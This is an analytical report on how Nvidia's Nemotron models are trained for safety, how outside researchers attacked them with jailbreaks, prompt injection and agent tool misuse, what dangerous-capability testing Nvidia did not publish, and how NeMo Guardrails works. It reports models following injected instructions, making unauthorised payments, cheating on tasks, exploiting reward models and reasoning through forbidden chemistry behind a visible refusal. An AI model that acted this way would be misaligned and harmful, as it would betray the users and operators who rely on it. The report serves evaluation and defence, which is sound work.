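After pretraining, Nvidia teaches Nemotron models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on example conversations and then applying reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives the fullest account of this safety training, and Nvidia reused most of the method for Ultra.

### How Nvidia writes the safety examples

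Nvidia created Super's safety examples in five steps:

1. Collect prompts. Nvidia began with four existing collections of harmful requests and common jailbreaks, including its own Aegis data. It added synthetic prompts meant to provoke over-refusal, demographic bias or the copying of copyrighted text, along with newer jailbreaks and prompt injections.
2. Choose a response mode. Small classifiers look for features such as a risk of self-harm or instructions hidden in the text. Nvidia combines their predictions with the prompt's safety category and other metadata to decide what kind of answer the model should give.
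3. Write a reasoning trace, a short passage that works out why the request may be unsafe and what limits apply to the answer.
4. Write the answer, based on the trace and in the chosen mode.
5. Filter the results. A moderation model checks the answers, and Nvidia discards any that it flags as unsafe.

The model's response modes include refusing with a brief explanation, offering support such as a helpline number, and answering only the harmless part of a request. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the model should summarise the email and ignore the instruction, because the user has done nothing wrong.

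The third and fourth steps follow deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI researchers introduced in December 2024. The researchers showed a model the text of a safety policy and had it reason about the policy before answering. They then trained the model on this reasoning and the answers, but without the policy text, so that it had to recall the rules. A model trained this way should handle unfamiliar requests better, because it learns reasons for refusing as well as examples of refusals.

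In Nvidia's version, classifiers choose the response mode before the reasoning is written. This keeps the examples consistent, but if the classifiers choose wrongly, the reasoning will support the wrong mode.

Nvidia produced about 45,000 safety examples for Super, less than 1% of the more than 7 million examples in the fine-tuning mixture. It had already used the four original prompt collections to train Nemotron 3 Nano, and it describes the explicit response modes as the main advance over Nano.

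### Reinforcement learning against jailbreaks and over-refusal

Nvidia then trained Super on 21 kinds of automatically scored task, including two it added for safety. One discourages over-refusal, and the other rewards resistance to jailbreaks. The two balance each other, since a model that refused everything would do well on the second and badly on the first.

Nvidia searched for hard jailbreaks by attacking an early version of Super with software that repeatedly rewrote each prompt, and kept the rewrites that succeeded most often. These make better training data than a fixed list of known attacks, but they may miss weaknesses that appeared later in training.

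In the last main stage, Nvidia trained Super with a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. Nvidia built the reward model on Alibaba's Qwen3 and gave it written principles, some of them about safety.

### What Nvidia added for Ultra

For Ultra, Nvidia kept Super's 45,000 English safety examples and translated them into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. It checked each translation by translating it back into English, and dropped those that differed too much from the original, about 10 to 15% per language. It then kept about 15,000 examples in each of these six languages, for a total of 135,000 including the English ones. Ultra supports ten languages, so three have no safety examples in this set.

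The larger change was an "agentic safety teacher" for prompt injection, one of the specialised models that Nvidia used to guide Ultra's training. In each practice task, a user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to read something, such as a support ticket or a résumé. The text contains a hidden instruction to use a different, more sensitive tool, for example to change records or send data to an outsider. A program checks whether the agent used that tool as the attacker wanted, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

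Super wrote the hidden instructions and revised each one until Nano followed it, and Nvidia kept only those that worked. Attacks that work on Nano may be too easy for the much larger Ultra, so the teacher may have prepared Ultra for weaker attacks than it will face.

Ultra learned from its teachers by attempting tasks itself. For every token it wrote, the relevant teacher supplied a score:

Score = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(Ultra's probability for the token)

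If the teacher gave a token a 20% probability and Ultra gave it 5%, the score would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. Training would then make Ultra more likely to choose that token. A negative score has the opposite effect. Ultra therefore gets feedback on each step of a long task, including the step where it starts to follow a hidden instruction.

### The results Nvidia publishes

Nvidia's main results for Super and Ultra include no figures for refusal, over-refusal, bias or resistance to jailbreaks. Nvidia also compares Ultra's scores on eleven benchmarks before and after it learned from the teachers, but none of those benchmarks measures prompt injection. Nvidia says it used its automatic check in evaluation as well as training, so it presumably knows how much the safety teacher helped.

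The closest thing to a safety result is Ultra's score for avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. A model scores well if it declines to answer when it would otherwise invent an answer. Ultra scored 4.8 after fine-tuning, 46.3 after reinforcement learning and 78.7 at the end of training, the highest of the seven open models that Nvidia compared. It answered 24.1% of the questions correctly, the second-lowest figure. Avoiding invented answers helps honest users but has little to do with misuse.

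Outside researchers have measured some of what Nvidia leaves out. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested Nano and two other small models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a user comment promoting a wrong answer, and on average they chose that answer 15.4% of the time. Further training reduced the average to 8.1%.

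### Refusing the right biology questions

*RefusalBench* is a public test of how well models distinguish dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. It has 47 sets of three prompts. The task stays the same within a set, but the biological risk rises from benign to borderline to dual-use (work that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes). Another 15 prompts are requests that a model should always refuse. Each model answers every prompt five times, and three other language models judge whether each answer is a refusal.

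The ranking depends on a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of should-refuse prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

RefusalBench (2026) gives a score of 1 to a model that refuses every dangerous request and no benign ones, and 0 to a model that refuses both equally often. Ultra refused 93.3% of the dangerous requests and 0.4% of the benign ones, according to the benchmark's change log. Its score of 0.93 put it second among 22 models.

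| Model | Benign prompts refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 0.97 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0% | 1% | 18% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0% | 1% | 7% | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 0.42 |

This is a good result for Nvidia's work against over-refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the benign prompts, so a biologist with an ordinary question would find Ultra much more helpful.

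But J leaves out the borderline and dual-use prompts. Grok, ranked just above Ultra, refused 82% of the dual-use prompts, while Ultra refused 18%. Refusing isn't always the right answer, because many people have good reasons to ask such questions, but Nvidia cannot check who is using a downloaded copy of Ultra.

Ultra answered 5 of the 75 attempts at prompts it should have refused. Three of those answers came from five attempts at the same prompt, so someone who was refused at first could have got an answer by asking again.

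The comparison with Super is less certain. Ultra refused only three more of the 75 attempts than Super did, and RefusalBench had replaced two of the three judges before testing Ultra, including an older Nvidia model. The new judges also agreed less often about Ultra's answers than about those of other models. RefusalBench measures only whether a model is willing to help, not whether its help would be useful to someone planning an attack.

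### Fixed tests and attackers that adapt

Ultra also does well on older public safety tests. The company Superagent.sh ran a set of these tests for Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and gave Ultra an overall score of 93.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.0.

Superagent.sh then had an AI agent, running on the open model GLM-5.2, look for new attacks. The agent started from each model's weakest results and changed its approach when an attempt failed. It also read the tested model's reasoning trace, which the older tests do not cover. An attack counted as successful only if it worked again on a second run and passed a review for false positives.

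| Area | Ultra's score on fixed tests | Successful new attacks on Ultra | Successful new attacks on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 98.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 99.5 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Resisting prompt injection | 99.4 | 11 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Protecting confidential data | 75.2 | 5 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Keeping to source material | 95.6 | 5 of 13 | 1 of 12 |

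Overall, 31 of 63 attacks on Ultra succeeded, compared with 6 of 60 on Opus, a gap too large to be due to chance. The individual rows have too few attacks for precise comparisons, and another run would produce different attacks. Ubicloud, the cloud company that commissioned the study, has some commercial interest in the result because it uses the study to argue for adding guardrails.

However, Superagent.sh reached Opus through Anthropic's own service, which may have added protections, and tested Ultra with almost nothing added to the model, so the gap doesn't come only from the models' weights. Ubicloud thinks the difference in setup explains much of the gap, though the study didn't test this.

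In one of the successful jailbreaks, Ultra refused a request about dangerous chemistry in its visible answer but worked through the forbidden material in its reasoning trace. A test that graded only the answer would count this as a safe refusal. But Ultra is an open model, so anyone who runs it can read the trace and get the material. Nvidia's training examples include traces with reasoning about safety, but Nvidia describes the final moderation check as a filter on responses. Nvidia could apply the same check to the traces.

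### Attacks on Ultra as an agent

The most detailed results for Ultra concern its use as an agent, which is what Nvidia mainly promotes it for. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave Ultra tools for managing files, trading and making payments, and serving a telecom company's customers. Four of the nine authors list Nvidia as an affiliation, so the test is not fully independent, although the results are unflattering to the company.

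The researchers used two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful, such as a transfer above an approved limit. An indirect attack is a prompt injection. There were 35 attacks of each kind in each of the three areas. The attack success rates, averaged over the three areas, were:

| Model without added protection | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9% | 7.6% |
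| GLM-5 | 45.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 54.3% | 61.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70.5% | 48.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Ultra carried out 74 of the 105 direct attacks, although it refused nearly all the harmful requests in the older public tests. The most likely reason is that the requests in those tests are for obviously harmful text, whereas an agent's harmful action can look like routine work. For example, a payment that breaks a company's rules may use the same tool as one that follows them. Most of the safety examples Nvidia describes are about what the model writes, so they may not teach it to recognise harmful actions.

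The safety teacher covered indirect attacks, yet about half of those attacks still succeeded against Ultra. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much the teacher helped, because there are no published results for a version of Ultra trained without it.

Li and colleagues then added a protective layer made of written safety rules and a program that can block or change an action before it happens. AI models designed a separate layer for each area. One model proposed rules after studying Ultra's failures on practice tasks, and another rejected rules that an attacker could evade by, for example, renaming a file. The researchers tested the layers on tasks that the designing models had not seen.

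| Area | Direct attacks, before and after | Indirect attacks, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 74.3% → 5.7% | 54.3% → 14.3% | 80.0% → 90.0% |
| Finance | 80.0% → 0% | 48.6% → 0% | 96.7% → 90.0% |
| Telecom | 57.1% → 2.9% | 42.9% → 11.4% | 86.7% → 90.0% |
| Average | 70.5% → 2.9% | 48.6% → 8.6% | 87.8% → 90.0% |

The layer works well because it can compare an action with the user's request even if it doesn't detect the attack. In a similar test with Qwen3.7-plus, hidden text turned an order to buy shares into an order to sell them. The layer did not detect the hidden text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

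The researchers did not test Ultra against attackers who adapted to its new protection. When they let an attacker adapt to the layer they had built for GLM-5.2, on a different benchmark, the attacker's success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% over sixteen attempts per task. A company that uses Ultra should therefore expect somewhat worse results than those in the table, though still far better than with no protection.

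The layer can protect a bank from a dishonest customer, or a user from a malicious web page. Like other guardrails, it does not stop someone who runs Ultra on their own hardware to cause harm. For that person, direct attacks already succeed 70.5% of the time before they try to remove Ultra's refusals.

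## What Nemotron releases disclose about dangerous-capability testing

A model that complies with an attacker's request does little damage if its help is poor, so dangerous-capability evaluations measure how good that help is. Nvidia reports no results from such evaluations for Nemotron 3 Ultra in the full technical report or in the model card's benchmark table and subcards. It may have run these tests and kept the results private, but outsiders cannot check them.

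### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluator begins with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what currently stops them. A novice who wants to grow a pathogen may know the textbook steps but not why a cell culture keeps dying. A criminal gang may be able to run existing hacking tools but not find new flaws. The evaluation should test whether the model can provide the help each attacker lacks.

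The evaluator then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, the common kinds are:

- multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, which measure knowledge;
- troubleshooting problems, such as working out why an experiment failed;
- capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text;
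- loss-of-control tests, which give an agent a task and the chance to cheat, evade monitoring or copy itself;
- trials with people, who attempt a harmless version of the task, or whose opinions the evaluator measures before and after a conversation.

The result of a trial with people is the uplift, meaning the difference the model makes compared with ordinary tools such as a search engine:

Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

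If 10 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31. The result is consistent with the model making no difference or quadrupling the success rate. Good trials therefore need many volunteers, which is one reason developers rely heavily on cheaper tests.

A model that makes each step of an attack a little more reliable could also make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

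An evaluator testing an open-weight model should remove its refusals, train it further in the dangerous subject and give it useful tools, as a capable attacker would. The evaluator should also compare the results with those from other open models, because the attacker can already download them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues (2025), describes the method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. The aim was to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

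The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it stopped refusing. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser available. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment.

The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss was only slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

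The study can't establish a true upper limit on the model's capabilities. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and someone with better data or a later training method might elicit stronger capabilities. But OpenAI explained what it tried and which comparison it based its decision on, so critics can dispute both.

### Beam, a close match for Ultra

A more recent comparison is Beam, the first open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection. Nvidia took part in Reflection's $2 billion funding round in October 2025, and Reflection used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for Beam's reinforcement learning, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

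Beam and Ultra are similar in size, and their developers promote both for coding and agents. The compute figures below use the same formula as before and cover only pretraining.

| | Beam | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 501 billion, 23 billion active | 550 billion, 55 billion active |
| Pretraining tokens | 23.8 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Estimated pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
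| Biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | A section on each | No results |
| Prompt injection | Test set-up and findings | Training method, no results |
| Outside safety testing | Gray Swan and Irregular | None |
| Space for safety in the technical report | About 40 pages | Five paragraphs |

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, tested how well Beam resists adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and whether it cheats on tasks. Irregular, an AI security company, ran a separate cyber evaluation. Reflection also reports red teaming by its own staff, outsiders and automated systems.

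Beam shows that a developer can publish this kind of evidence about a large open model and still release it. Reflection did this on its first attempt, with far less money than Nvidia. The number of pages doesn't show that Beam is safe or that Reflection's tests were good.

### Nvidia's releases compared

Nvidia's documents for its main language models contain much less. The second column of the table below names the document, or part of one, that each row covers.

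| Release | Coverage | CBRN, cyber, autonomy or persuasion tests | WMDP or garak | Outside safety testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | Card for the Instruct version | None | garak | None identified |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, April 2025 | Benchmark table in the card | None | None | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | Safety and security subcard | None | None | None |
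| Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 | Main results in the technical report | None | None | None |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | Complete technical report; benchmark table and subcards | None | None | None |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, August 2026 | Benchmark table in the card | None | None | None |

The finding for Ultra is the strongest because it covers the whole technical report. Where a row covers only a benchmark table or a subcard, Nvidia could have mentioned a test elsewhere. The table also stops before October's Super VL and Bolt.

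Nvidia listed more adversarial tests for Nemotron-4 340B, the oldest model, than for any other. In the model card, it named garak, its scanner for weaknesses in language models, along with its Aegis content-safety test and human red teaming. These tests don't measure how much a model would help with a weapon, but the list showed customers what kinds of attack Nvidia had tried. Two years later, Nvidia released a much more capable model and mentioned neither garak nor human red teaming in the technical report or the subcards.

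Lightning is a small model with the same total and active parameter counts as Nano, which came out eight months earlier. NVIDIA reports that Lightning scores 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 34.1% for Nano. A dangerous-capability test result for Nano would therefore be a poor substitute for a test of Lightning.

### What Ultra's other results suggest

Some of the ordinary benchmarks in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* measure skills that an attacker could use. Ultra scored 87.0% on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The six open models that Nvidia compared it with scored between 86.1% and 91.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Ultra ranked third of the seven models.

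ProfBench comes a little closer to measuring practical help. Its tasks include research problems written for people with doctorates in chemistry and physics, and the model can search the web. Ultra scored 56.0, the same as the much larger Kimi K2.6. But that score also covers finance and consulting, and Nvidia doesn't give a separate score for chemistry.

These scores suggest that Ultra has enough scientific knowledge and computer skill to make a dangerous-capability test worth running. They can't replace the test, because a model could answer GPQA questions well and still give bad advice about a failed laboratory procedure, or the other way round.

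Nvidia also discloses a finding and a precaution that bear on loss of control. It found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model that scored their answers. It also tried to prevent cheating while training Ultra's software-engineering teacher. Each practice task contained a real bug, and the agent might have found the official fix in the project's later history, so Nvidia deleted that history and blocked commands that could download it again.

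This was sensible engineering, and few companies would describe it in such detail. But Nvidia treats cheating only as an obstacle to training. It doesn't report how often the finished model cheats when it can, which Gray Swan's reward-hacking test of Beam was meant to measure.

### Missing results and missing tests

Nvidia runs some safety tests without publishing the results, so these gaps don't show that it never tests for dangerous capabilities. In the Ultra card, Nvidia says it used two datasets to evaluate the model's content safety, but it gives no scores. The contributors to Ultra's technical report include Leon Derczynski, who created garak, so Nvidia had the expertise to scan the model. In its risk assessment, Nvidia also describes expert red teaming and early-warning benchmarks for frontier models, though it doesn't consider Ultra a frontier model.

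There can be good reasons to withhold the contents of a test. A list of the biology questions that a model answered best would help people who want to cause harm, and a cyber test loses its value once the answers are public. But Nvidia could say that it tested Ultra for help with biological weapons, describe the method in general terms and state the conclusion without revealing those contents.

An unpublished test is not much more useful than no test to someone deciding whether to trust the release. A good result would be reassuring only if outsiders could see what Nvidia compared the model with and whether it had removed the model's refusals before testing. Publishing a bad result would matter even more, because companies that run Ultra could then restrict its use in the affected area.

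### The argument that Nemotron trails the frontier

Nvidia could argue that it has less reason to run these tests than OpenAI or Anthropic because its models are weaker. If the best models are not yet dangerous, weaker ones should not be either, and expensive tests would be a waste.

This comparison works only if someone has tested the stronger model and found it safe enough, with a margin. It was sound in the gpt-oss study because OpenAI had already assessed o3. Nvidia can't simply apply OpenAI's conclusion to Ultra, because Ultra was the highest-scoring American open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index at release, which put it ahead of gpt-oss.

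Comparing Ultra with the best closed models doesn't help either, because their developers no longer describe them as harmless. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with additional protections against CBRN misuse. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. Ultra came out a year later with broadly similar scores:

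| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 79.6% | 87.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 70.7% |

The two companies used different test settings, and Nvidia trained Ultra on a great deal of material resembling benchmark questions, so the scores may overstate its ability. They don't show that Ultra knows as much virology as Opus 4, but they weaken the argument that Ultra is safe because it trails the frontier. Being a year behind is reassuring only if frontier models were safe a year ago, and Anthropic was already unsure of that then.

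### The argument that attackers have other open models

A better argument for doing less is that an attacker can already download an equally capable model, so Ultra could add almost no risk.

Added risk is the right thing to measure, and OpenAI measured it for gpt-oss. To measure it for Nemotron, Nvidia would still have to make the comparison in the dangerous fields themselves and consider more than the quality of a single answer.

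Speed is one example. Nvidia reports that Ultra generates text up to 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 on the same kind of hardware. For an attack in which failure costs little and success is easy to recognise, such as searching software for a flaw, a faster model gets more attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

Chance of success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^number of attempts

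Suppose a slower model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, while Ultra has a 5% chance per attempt but can make five attempts in the same time. Ultra's overall chance is then about 23%, so it is more useful to this attacker even though it is the weaker model.

The numbers in this example are invented, and Ultra's speed advantage depends on the task. Nvidia measured that advantage on tasks with short inputs and long outputs. Ultra is slower than Qwen 3.5 when the input is long and the output short, and an agent that reads a large codebase may spend much of its time on such tasks. Even so, evaluators should compare what models achieve with the same amount of computing, as well as per attempt.

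An evaluator who asks a dangerous question only once could seriously underestimate what a patient attacker would get. Nvidia's own mathematics results show how much repeated effort can achieve. On the 2025 Putnam competition, Nvidia gave Ultra 128 initial attempts at each proof, then had it check and refine them over several rounds. Ultra earned 116 of 120 points.

### What further training can add

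Nvidia also published Ultra's base version, which hasn't been through the fine-tuning stage that included safety examples. An attacker who starts from that version has no trained refusals to remove, though they must do more work to turn it into a useful assistant. Nvidia's published training recipes and practice environments would help a malicious team as well as honest researchers.

Nvidia's report contains good evidence that further training makes a real difference. To create a teacher model for scientific and mathematical reasoning, Nvidia fine-tuned an intermediate version of Ultra on 40 billion tokens, just 0.2% of the amount used in pretraining, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

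| Benchmark | Intermediate Ultra | After further training | Released Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6% | 32.1% | 26.7% |
| Apex Shortlist (hard mathematics) | 68.9% | 85.4% | 74.9% |

The released model learned from this teacher but recovered only part of the gain. Testing only the released model would therefore understate what someone could achieve by training it further.

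The fine-tuning stage would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations by the usual formula. If each GPU sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the stage would take about 7,300 GPU-hours and cost roughly $37,000 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. The estimate excludes the reinforcement learning, the cost of producing good training data and the engineers' time. Most criminals could not do this, but a well-funded group could.

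Nvidia itself encourages users to specialise its models in chemistry, a sensitive field, by offering a dataset and training recipes for it with Nemotron for Science. Nothing in the package suggests that the data are dangerous, but a safety test of Super VL as released would not cover a version that a user could train to be better at chemistry. Nvidia should test the model after applying its own recipe, which would be easy because it already has everything it needs.

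All of this matters more because Nvidia can't withdraw the weights if it turns out to have underestimated the model.

### The promise Nvidia has already made

Both arguments for doing less concern what Nvidia ought to do, not what it promised in September 2023. The White House commitments it made then applied to Ultra in full. They included red teaming to check whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and reporting on the dangerous-capability evaluations where publication is responsible.

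The clause limits red teaming to relevant dangers, so Nvidia might not have to test Ultra's control of physical machinery. But Nvidia could hardly call Ultra's ability to carry out cyberattacks irrelevant, since it promotes Ultra as an agent that writes code and uses a command line.

Nvidia may have kept its promise to test, but it has not published the evaluation results it promised for Ultra. The exception for cases where publication would be irresponsible could justify publishing only a short summary, but not omitting the subject altogether.

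### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers can fill part of this gap, but most of their published work on Ultra concerns its willingness to help. RefusalBench and the studies by Ubicloud and by Li and colleagues do not test whether Ultra's answers would enable a novice to complete a difficult experiment, or whether it could break into a realistic network.

Governments can test open models in the same way. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that included cyber tasks. A similar evaluation of Ultra would be useful, especially in biology and chemistry, where officials may have secret information about which steps hold attackers back. But outside tests usually come after the release, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

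### A proportionate amount of testing

Nvidia doesn't need to run a large human trial for every model. It could begin with cheap tests of knowledge, troubleshooting and hacking, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If a small model such as Lightning did clearly worse than an open model that evaluators had already found to be below a danger threshold, Nvidia could publish the scores without testing further.

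A model that came close to the threshold, or that was Nvidia's most capable so far, would need a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Nvidia is unusually well prepared to run one because it makes the GPUs, wrote the reinforcement-learning software, and used thousands of GPUs to train Ultra. The test would mainly require time from specialists in biology, chemistry and security, some of whom Nvidia would have to hire from outside.

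Nemotron 4 Super is the next obvious candidate for a full test. Nvidia presented it in Washington with the slogan "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*) and wants customers to run such models on their own machines. The release is due in early 2027, so Nvidia still has time to test the model and publish the results before it releases the weights.

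## NeMo Guardrails: programmable rules around a language model

NeMo Guardrails is free software that checks and steers a language model's inputs and outputs. Nvidia released it in April 2023, and Finkle describes it as a way to keep text responses accurate, appropriate and secure. It works with models from many companies. Businesses building products on Nemotron 3 Ultra can use it to follow the model card's advice to add guardrails.

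*NeMo Guardrails*, by Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues at Nvidia (2023), distinguishes rails that a developer trains into a model from "programmable" rails that run outside it. A developer can change a programmable rail by editing a text file, whereas changing a trained rail requires many labelled examples and further training. The software sits between the application and the model, so it can stop a message before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user.

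### One message through the five rails

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what interest a savings account pays and wants to move £200 into it. If the bank uses all five kinds of rail, they run in the following order, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*:

1. Input rails check the customer's message. They can reject it, for example as a jailbreak, or alter it, for example by masking a card number that the customer didn't need to type.
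2. Retrieval rails check the documents that the assistant looks up. One could remove last year's rate sheet before the model reads it.
3. Dialog rails choose what the assistant does next, such as asking the customer to confirm the amount.
4. Execution rails check calls to other software. One could check the amount and the destination before the bank's system moves the money, and then check the system's response.
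5. Output rails check the finished reply. They can edit or block it, for example if the interest rate in it doesn't match the rate sheet.

The bank can leave out any of these. Input and output rails are the most common, according to Nvidia's *Guardrail Types*. A rail can use ordinary code, a separate classifier such as one of Nvidia's guard models, or a language model that answers a yes-or-no question. In 2023, for example, Nvidia's output rail used a language model to check whether the reply was legal, ethical and harmless.

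### A dialog rail in Colang

Developers write dialog rails in Colang, a rule language that Nvidia designed as a mixture of English and Python. This rule stops the bank's assistant from giving investment advice:

```
define user ask for investment advice
  "Should I buy shares in an oil company?"
  "Which fund will do best next year?"
  "Is this a good time to buy gold?"
```

define bot decline investment advice
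  "I can't give investment advice, but I can help with your accounts."

define flow investment advice
  user ask for investment advice
  bot decline investment advice
```

The phrase "ask for investment advice" is a canonical form, a short standard description of what a message means. The three questions under it are examples of messages with that meaning, and the flow at the end links such messages to the assistant's next step.

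Now suppose a customer writes, "Would you put my savings into tech shares?" The software handles the message in three steps:

1. It matches the message to a standard form. It searches the developer's examples for those closest in meaning and puts them in a prompt (Nvidia's sample prompt has five). The language model then writes a standard form for the new message, ideally "ask for investment advice".
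2. It chooses the next step. The form matches the bank's flow, so the software selects "decline investment advice" without consulting the model. If no flow matched, the model would propose a next step.
3. It produces the reply. The bank has written one, so the software uses it. If the bank had only named the step, the model would write a suitable reply.

The second step is as predictable as any other program when a flow matches, but the first depends on the model. If the model labels the question "ask about savings accounts", the investment rule does not apply. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the system's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar examples. The model can also write a new form that means the same as an existing one but appears in no flow, such as "request share tips". Developers can reduce this problem by accepting forms that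 are close enough in meaning.

### The 2023 experiments

Rebedea and colleagues tested the matching step on 231 messages covering 77 kinds of banking request. The table shows how often each model produced the right form.

| Model | Exact wording required | Similar wording accepted |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 76% | Not reported |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 70% | 76% |
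| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 73% |
| Dolly v2 3B | 32% | 62% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo improved so much in the second column because it tended to vary its wording. Text-davinci-003 did worse with fewer examples, falling from 77% to 65% with three of each kind of request and to 50% with one. The bank's rule above has only three examples, so it would probably need more. A single forbidden topic may be easier to recognise than 77 overlapping ones, but even the best result here would have left a bank with many mistakes.

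The researchers tested the moderation rails on 200 prompts from Anthropic's public datasets, half of them harmful and half helpful.

| Model | Rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Input and output | About 99% | 2% |

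The rails made a large difference to text-davinci-003, which refused little by itself. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they stopped about six more of the 100 harmful prompts than the model did alone, and blocked two of the 100 helpful ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many of the requests users send are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 requests to the bank were harmful, the rails would stop about 6 more harmful requests and block about 198 harmless ones.

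Two other rails look for false statements. The fact-checking rail uses a model to judge whether a source text supports an answer, and it was right about 80% of the time on questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions with source passages. The hallucination rail has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, because invented answers tend to vary. The researchers tried it on 20 questions with false premises, such as when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. On its own, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised the false premise or hedged on 65% of them, and the rail raised this to 95%, a gain of only six questions. The rail would also miss a false answer that the model repeats every time.

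The three-step method for dialog rails roughly tripled the cost and delay of a reply. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety, but to combine it with a model that already has safety training. They described their sample applications as demonstrations rather than ready-made safety features.

### Protection, delay and cost in later tests

Nvidia later tested a company chatbot built on Llama 3.1 70B, using small models trained for each check. Nvidia's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports the results on 215 interactions.

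| Checks | Policy violations detected | Average delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds | 112.9 |
| Content safety | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds | 101.2 |
| Content safety and jailbreaks | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds | 99.0 |
| Content safety, jailbreaks and topic | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds | 98.7 |

With all three checks, the share of violations missed fell from 25% to about 1%. The delay rose by just over half a second, mostly because of the first check, and generation slowed by 13%. That would be a worthwhile trade-off for most chatbots. However, Nvidia wrote the policies and assembled the test cases itself, and the results don't include a separate figure for harmless requests that the checks blocked. Topic control raised the share of violations caught by nearly ten percentage points, so many of the violations were probably off-topic questions rather than dangerous requests.

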